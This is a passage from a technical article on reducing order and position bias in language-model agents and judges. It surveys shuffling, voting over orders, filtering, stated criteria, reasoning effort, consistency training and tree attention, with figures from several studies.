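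A claim can also be about one particular order. If a company always shows its agent the same account list, the A-first plan really does add only 3.3 points with that list, but it is a mistake to apply that figure to other lists.

Reversing the order changed some of Jev's choices but hardly changed the overall ranking. The scores that the researchers derived from all the comparisons had a correlation of 0.982 between the two orders. Using one order would therefore have been enough for a researcher who only needed the ranking, but not for finding the winner of a particular close pair.

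A small audit can show whether a result is this robust. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give in to users' views, repeated 60 items per model with the first question's options reversed. Models favoured the first option by 2.1 points on average, and were 8.7 points more consistent when the option they preferred came first. The study then balanced the order in its measure of how firmly a model held its view, and all but one of the related conclusions stood.

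Such an audit can miss small effects. If none of 60 independent choices changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 6%, so order could explain a 3-point difference between two conditions, but probably not a 30-point one.

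## Reducing order effects in a working agent

An evaluator can run a task in many orders and average the results, but a working agent acts once, on whichever order it receives, and can't average actions such as payments after taking them.

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the list before the model reads it. If an agent always picks the first of five equally good weather services, a fixed order sends every call to the same provider, while shuffling gives each provider about a fifth of the calls. This is fairer to the providers, but the agent still chooses by position. Shuffling doesn't improve the agent's judgment of any single list, so when one tool is the correct choice, it helps if the fixed order had put that tool in a bad position and hurts if it had put it in a good one.

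Shuffling the options needs no extra model calls and stops a seller from buying the top place, but it also discards any useful ranking. If software can rank the options reliably, it makes more sense to put the best one in the place the model favours, although a model update can change which place that is. Shuffling also does not reduce a model's preference for particular tools, as Blankenstein and colleagues point out.

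### Voting over several orders

Software can instead show the model several orders and act on the majority:

1. The software pauses the agent at a choice and makes five copies of its context, which differ only in the order of the options.
2. The model proposes a call in each copy, but the software doesn't execute any of them yet.
3. The software counts the proposals by tool or record, whatever place it had in the list, and executes one call for the winner.

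Suppose a task takes ten model calls, three of which choose from a list. A five-order vote on those three choices brings the total to 7 + 3 × 5 = 22 calls, and a vote at every step brings it to 50. The number of tokens processed also depends on where the list is. If a 20,000-token context ends with a 1,000-token list, the five copies of the context share their first 19,000 tokens. With caching, the model then processes 19,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 24,000 tokens per vote. If the list is at the start, the copies share almost nothing, and the model processes 5 × 20,000 = 100,000 tokens.

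To make fewer calls, an agent can run one order and its reverse, then run the other three orders only if the first two results disagree. If they disagree on 20% of choices, the average is 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 calls per choice. In a list with an odd number of items, the middle item stays in place when the list is reversed, so the agent should also do the extra runs when both results pick that item.

Voting across reordered lists fails when position alone decides the choice. An agent that always picks the first tool gives each tool one vote over the five rotations of a five-tool list. With two tools, five runs can't be split evenly between the two orders, so the tool that comes first in three of them wins.

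Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured how much averaging a model's predictions over several orders reduces order effects. A decision model returns a probability for each option in a single pass instead of writing text, and developers use such models to route requests or choose an agent's next tool. The researchers trained one with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on seven datasets. Its average accuracy was 67.9%, but it answered only 57.5% of questions correctly in every order they tried, a gap of 10.4 points. Averaging its probabilities over two random orders cut the gap to 7.0 points, four orders cut it to 5.0, and eight cut it to 3.5.

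Longer lists of options require averaging over more orders. On a test of sorting users' requests by intent, averaging over eight orders left a gap of 0.1 points with four options and 2.8 points with 60. Rotating the options worked less well than ordering them randomly, probably because rotation mostly preserves their relative order. On a ten-option exam, ten rotations left a gap of 8.7 points, while eight random orders left 7.8.

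Voting only on the important choices leaves the others subject to order effects, which accumulate. Liu and colleagues also tested ten existing decision models on multi-step web tasks. By the tenth step, even the most stable model had taken different paths under the two orders in 46.6% of pairs.

### Less bias without better judgment

Averaging over orders sometimes makes the answers more accurate as well as more stable. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, averaging over all 24 orders of four options raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a reading test from 61.2% to 68.3%. FlanT5 11B, which was much less sensitive to order, gained only 0.1 points, from 88.8% to 88.9%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites another study in which rotating the options often improved accuracy.

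Balancing the order helped model judges less consistently. In the grading test by Xu and colleagues, balanced orders removed any position's average advantage by design. Compared with ten gradings in one fixed order, they detectably improved agreement with human ratings in eight of 12 comparisons. On a set of stories, the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.075 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.070 for Gemma 3 27B, both of which were strongly biased. It rose by 0.021 for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no bias, and that increase could be due to chance.

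Xu and colleagues conclude that permuting the scores improves agreement with people only when the judge was strongly biased to begin with. Gemma 3 12B was an exception. It was more biased on these stories than GPT-OSS-20B, but its agreement with people didn't improve. A judge can have other faults that reordering doesn't correct. The choice of method still matters to anyone using the scores, because switching from the fixed order to balanced orders changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41% of prompts where several answers competed.

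A method that takes less computation is to measure a model's average preference for each position once, then correct every later answer for it. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the gap grew from 10.4 to 12.5 points. They suggest that most of the order sensitivity was specific to individual questions, so a single correction for all of them couldn't remove it. Poor estimates from the smaller datasets probably widened the gap further.

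### Filtering, then drawing at random

An agent usually decides which tools could do the job and which of those to use together. Blankenstein and colleagues separate the two decisions. A small model, Qwen3 14B, reads the request and the list of tools and returns only the suitable ones. Software then picks one at random, and the agent sees only that tool.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, this reduced the distance from even shares from 0.338 to 0.108 across tools and from 0.422 to 0.079 across positions. It requires one extra call to a small model but shortens the agent's own prompt.

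The researchers tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each. Over 99% of the tools it returned were suitable, but it found only 89% of the suitable ones. When exactly two tools were suitable, it missed one of them in 46% of requests, leaving only one suitable tool to draw. If the filter tends to miss the same tool, or tools in the same position in the list, the bias has only moved from the final choice to the filter. The filter is also a language model reading a list, so it needs its own test for order effects.

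An even draw is also wrong when the remaining options differ in quality. If one of five suitable services is clearly more reliable, the draw picks it only 20% of the time. Software should never draw at random between two customers with the same name. When the filter returns more than one matching record, the agent should ask the user for another detail.

### Seeing every option before acting

An agent that pays the first plumber to reply, or answers after opening one document, needs a different remedy. The software can withhold the tool that commits the agent to a choice, such as the payment tool, until the agent has received every offer or opened every document on a shortlist. The software also needs a deadline, because a plumber may never reply.

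There is little direct evidence that this works. In the search experiment with invented facts, Claude Opus 5 tended to answer correctly when it opened the right document, but MiniMax M2.5 often answered incorrectly even after opening it. The rule can only prevent an agent from stopping early. The shopping agents in ACES had all eight products on one page and still favoured certain positions, so an agent that has seen every option may still need a vote or a clear criterion.

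The rule adds waiting time and requires one or more calls per option, so it suits a shortlist of five better than 100 search results.

Showing the options twice might also help, because the model can use everything before the second copy when processing it. In Ok and Lee's reading tests, repeating the options after the passage recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by putting the passage last. It is unclear whether this would also work for a list of tools.

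### Giving the model something to choose by

Order has less influence when the model has a clear reason to prefer one option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) showed seven open models pairs of investment portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, whichever portfolio was there. Models did this in none of the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. They did it in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were equally good by the model's own estimated preferences.

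Stating a criterion can turn an open trade-off into a clear choice. "Book a good hotel" leaves the model to weigh price against location, but "book the cheapest hotel within a kilometre of the station" usually has one answer. That this would reduce order effects is an inference from the portfolio results, where the options changed but the instruction did not.

Telling a model to disregard order helps much less. Xu and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore the order of the scores left 99% of the position effect in place, and the "ignore position" prompt didn't help the ACES shopping agents much either. Giving the judge two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the effect to 66% of its original size, apparently because the judge then had something to compare the options with.

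Some ties will remain, and software can break them more reliably than the model can. It might compare total prices, then delivery times if the prices are within 1%. If the options are still tied, it might choose one at random and log the draw. A rule such as "take the first alphabetically" would only replace one arbitrary preference with another.

Adding a selection criterion to the prompt takes only a sentence, but whoever writes it has to know what users want. An agent told to pick the cheapest hotel will do so even when one for two euros more is far better. Sellers can also manipulate whatever the criterion measures, for example by moving part of the price into a fee.

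### Does more reasoning help?

Raising the reasoning effort is easy, but the evidence conflicts on whether it helps. Thinking modes made answers to exam questions steadier, and higher effort reduced position effects among Wadi and Ma's shopping agents. But larger reasoning budgets didn't reliably reduce anchoring, and in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the estimated position bias in three of four small models and reversed it in the fourth.

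Between two equally good portfolios, the estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B picks the first one 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it. But reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves. Dividing each position coefficient by the model's sensitivity to the portfolios' value shows how much the first place is worth, in units of roughly one percentage point of expected return:

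| Model | Position coefficient, no reasoning | With reasoning | Worth of first place, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Llama's bias roughly tripled by this measure, while its coefficient grew fifteenfold. The reversal in Qwen is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Across ten random samples of portfolio pairs, Qwen's average coefficient without reasoning was already −0.987, so the coefficient's sign depends on which pairs the researchers use.

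Model size alone can't explain the conflict, because step-by-step reasoning made the same Llama model more consistent in another study. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, tested the model on four sets of paired answers to judge and three multiple-choice exams, and reasoning raised its consistency across orders on all seven. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 25.2% to 68.2%.

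Without reasoning, Llama changed its verdict with the order, or failed to give a usable one, in about three quarters of the MT-Bench pairs, so it had a lot of room to improve. But in the portfolio study, it only slightly preferred the option listed first before reasoning. After reasoning, its choices were sensitive to order in both studies.

The task probably matters too, because a model can't work out how much risk an unnamed investor wants to take, however long it reasons. But the task doesn't explain everything, since Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning even when judges graded texts against written descriptions of each score. GPT-OSS-20B's position bias on the stories fell sharply from low to medium effort and then rose slightly at high effort.

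Prompt wording is another possible cause, because asking for reasoning changes the prompt as well as the amount of text the model writes. In the portfolio study, rewording the question in neutral terms, without reasoning, lowered Llama's score for treating identical portfolios alike from 0.84 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. To separate the effects of task and prompt, researchers could run the same portfolios with and without reasoning, and with and without a stated rule for trading return against risk. If reasoning reduced the bias only when the prompt included the rule, the missing rule would be the likely cause.

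Until someone runs that test, more reasoning is reasonable to try for choices with a discoverable answer, but risky for matters of taste. It also makes every call cost more.

### Training for consistency

Developers who control a model's weights can train it to make the same choice in every order. The method of Zheng and colleagues uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward:

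1. Each multiple-choice question appears in five orders, the four rotations and the reverse of the original. Each pair of answers appears in both orders.
2. The model writes several responses to each version.
3. A response earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if not. It earns a further +1 if it agrees with the choices made in the other orders, and −1 if not.
4. The training compares each response's reward with the average over all orders of the same question.

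After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both orders for 88.0% of MT-Bench pairs when it reasoned before judging, compared with 68.2% before training. Training with reinforcement learning but without the two consistency components reached 80.6%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the task.

The reward also has a weakness. On an exam question, a correct response that disagrees with the majority earns +1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong response that agrees with it earns −1 + 1 = 0. Apart from small terms for length and format, they score the same, so the reward does little to correct a model that starts out mostly wrong on a question.

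The trained model remained sensitive to position on JudgeBench, a harder set of paired answers. Its verdicts were consistent for 79.0% of pairs when only the labels moved, but for 45.5% when only the order of the answers changed. In training, labels and positions had always moved together. Someone who buys a model trained this way should test it with the format their agent uses.

Reshuffling the options in ordinary training data is simpler but helped little. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, two passes through reshuffled data reduced the gap from 10.4 to 9.8 points, and four passes reduced it to 9.5. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 59.5% to 57.1% after four passes, probably because the model began to memorize the examples. Four passes without reshuffling widened the gap to 14.2 points, so reshuffling did help, but repeating the data cancelled most of the benefit.

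Training can work very well at reducing order effects in a single narrow task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk. The training penalised the model for favouring either of two identical portfolios and for changing its preference when a pair swapped places. The model then chose the first option 49.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for an earlier version. The new version also had more training data, and both versions faced only portfolio choices.

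Another approach is to average over many orders only during training. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's average answer over all the orders, so that the small model can then answer in one pass. The small model only approximates that average, so some order sensitivity can remain.

### Models that read options as a set

A change to the attention mask can remove order effects completely. In tree attention, each option's tokens can attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options. Every option also starts from the same position number, as if it came directly after the question. In the three-flight example, the model's representation of flight C would be identical wherever it appeared in the list, and the model could compare prices only at the final token, which attends to all three flights.

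Liu and colleagues compared this design with other remedies on their 1.7-billion-parameter model. The gap in the table is the average accuracy minus the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order tested.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1× |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 8× |
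| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Read each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

Tree attention did not reduce accuracy when the model was trained with it, but adding it to an already trained model lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. It made each training step about 20% slower. With 151 options, a typical decision took 44 milliseconds with tree attention, compared with 41 for the ordinary model and almost five seconds for averaging over every rotation.

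A model needs to read each option together with the question, but apparently not together with the other options. The model that read each option separately from the question lost 7.4 points. On questions with a negation, such as "which of these is not a mammal", it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. This agrees with Ok and Lee's finding that accuracy falls when option tokens can't use information from the passage.

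The evidence covers one family of base models with up to 4 billion parameters, tested only on choosing from a list. A company that uses a large model through an API can't change the model's attention mask. It could use a small order-invariant model to choose the tool and the large model for the rest of the task, but the small model may understand the request less well. Tree attention also removes order that carries meaning, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a dated history or a sequence of instructions.
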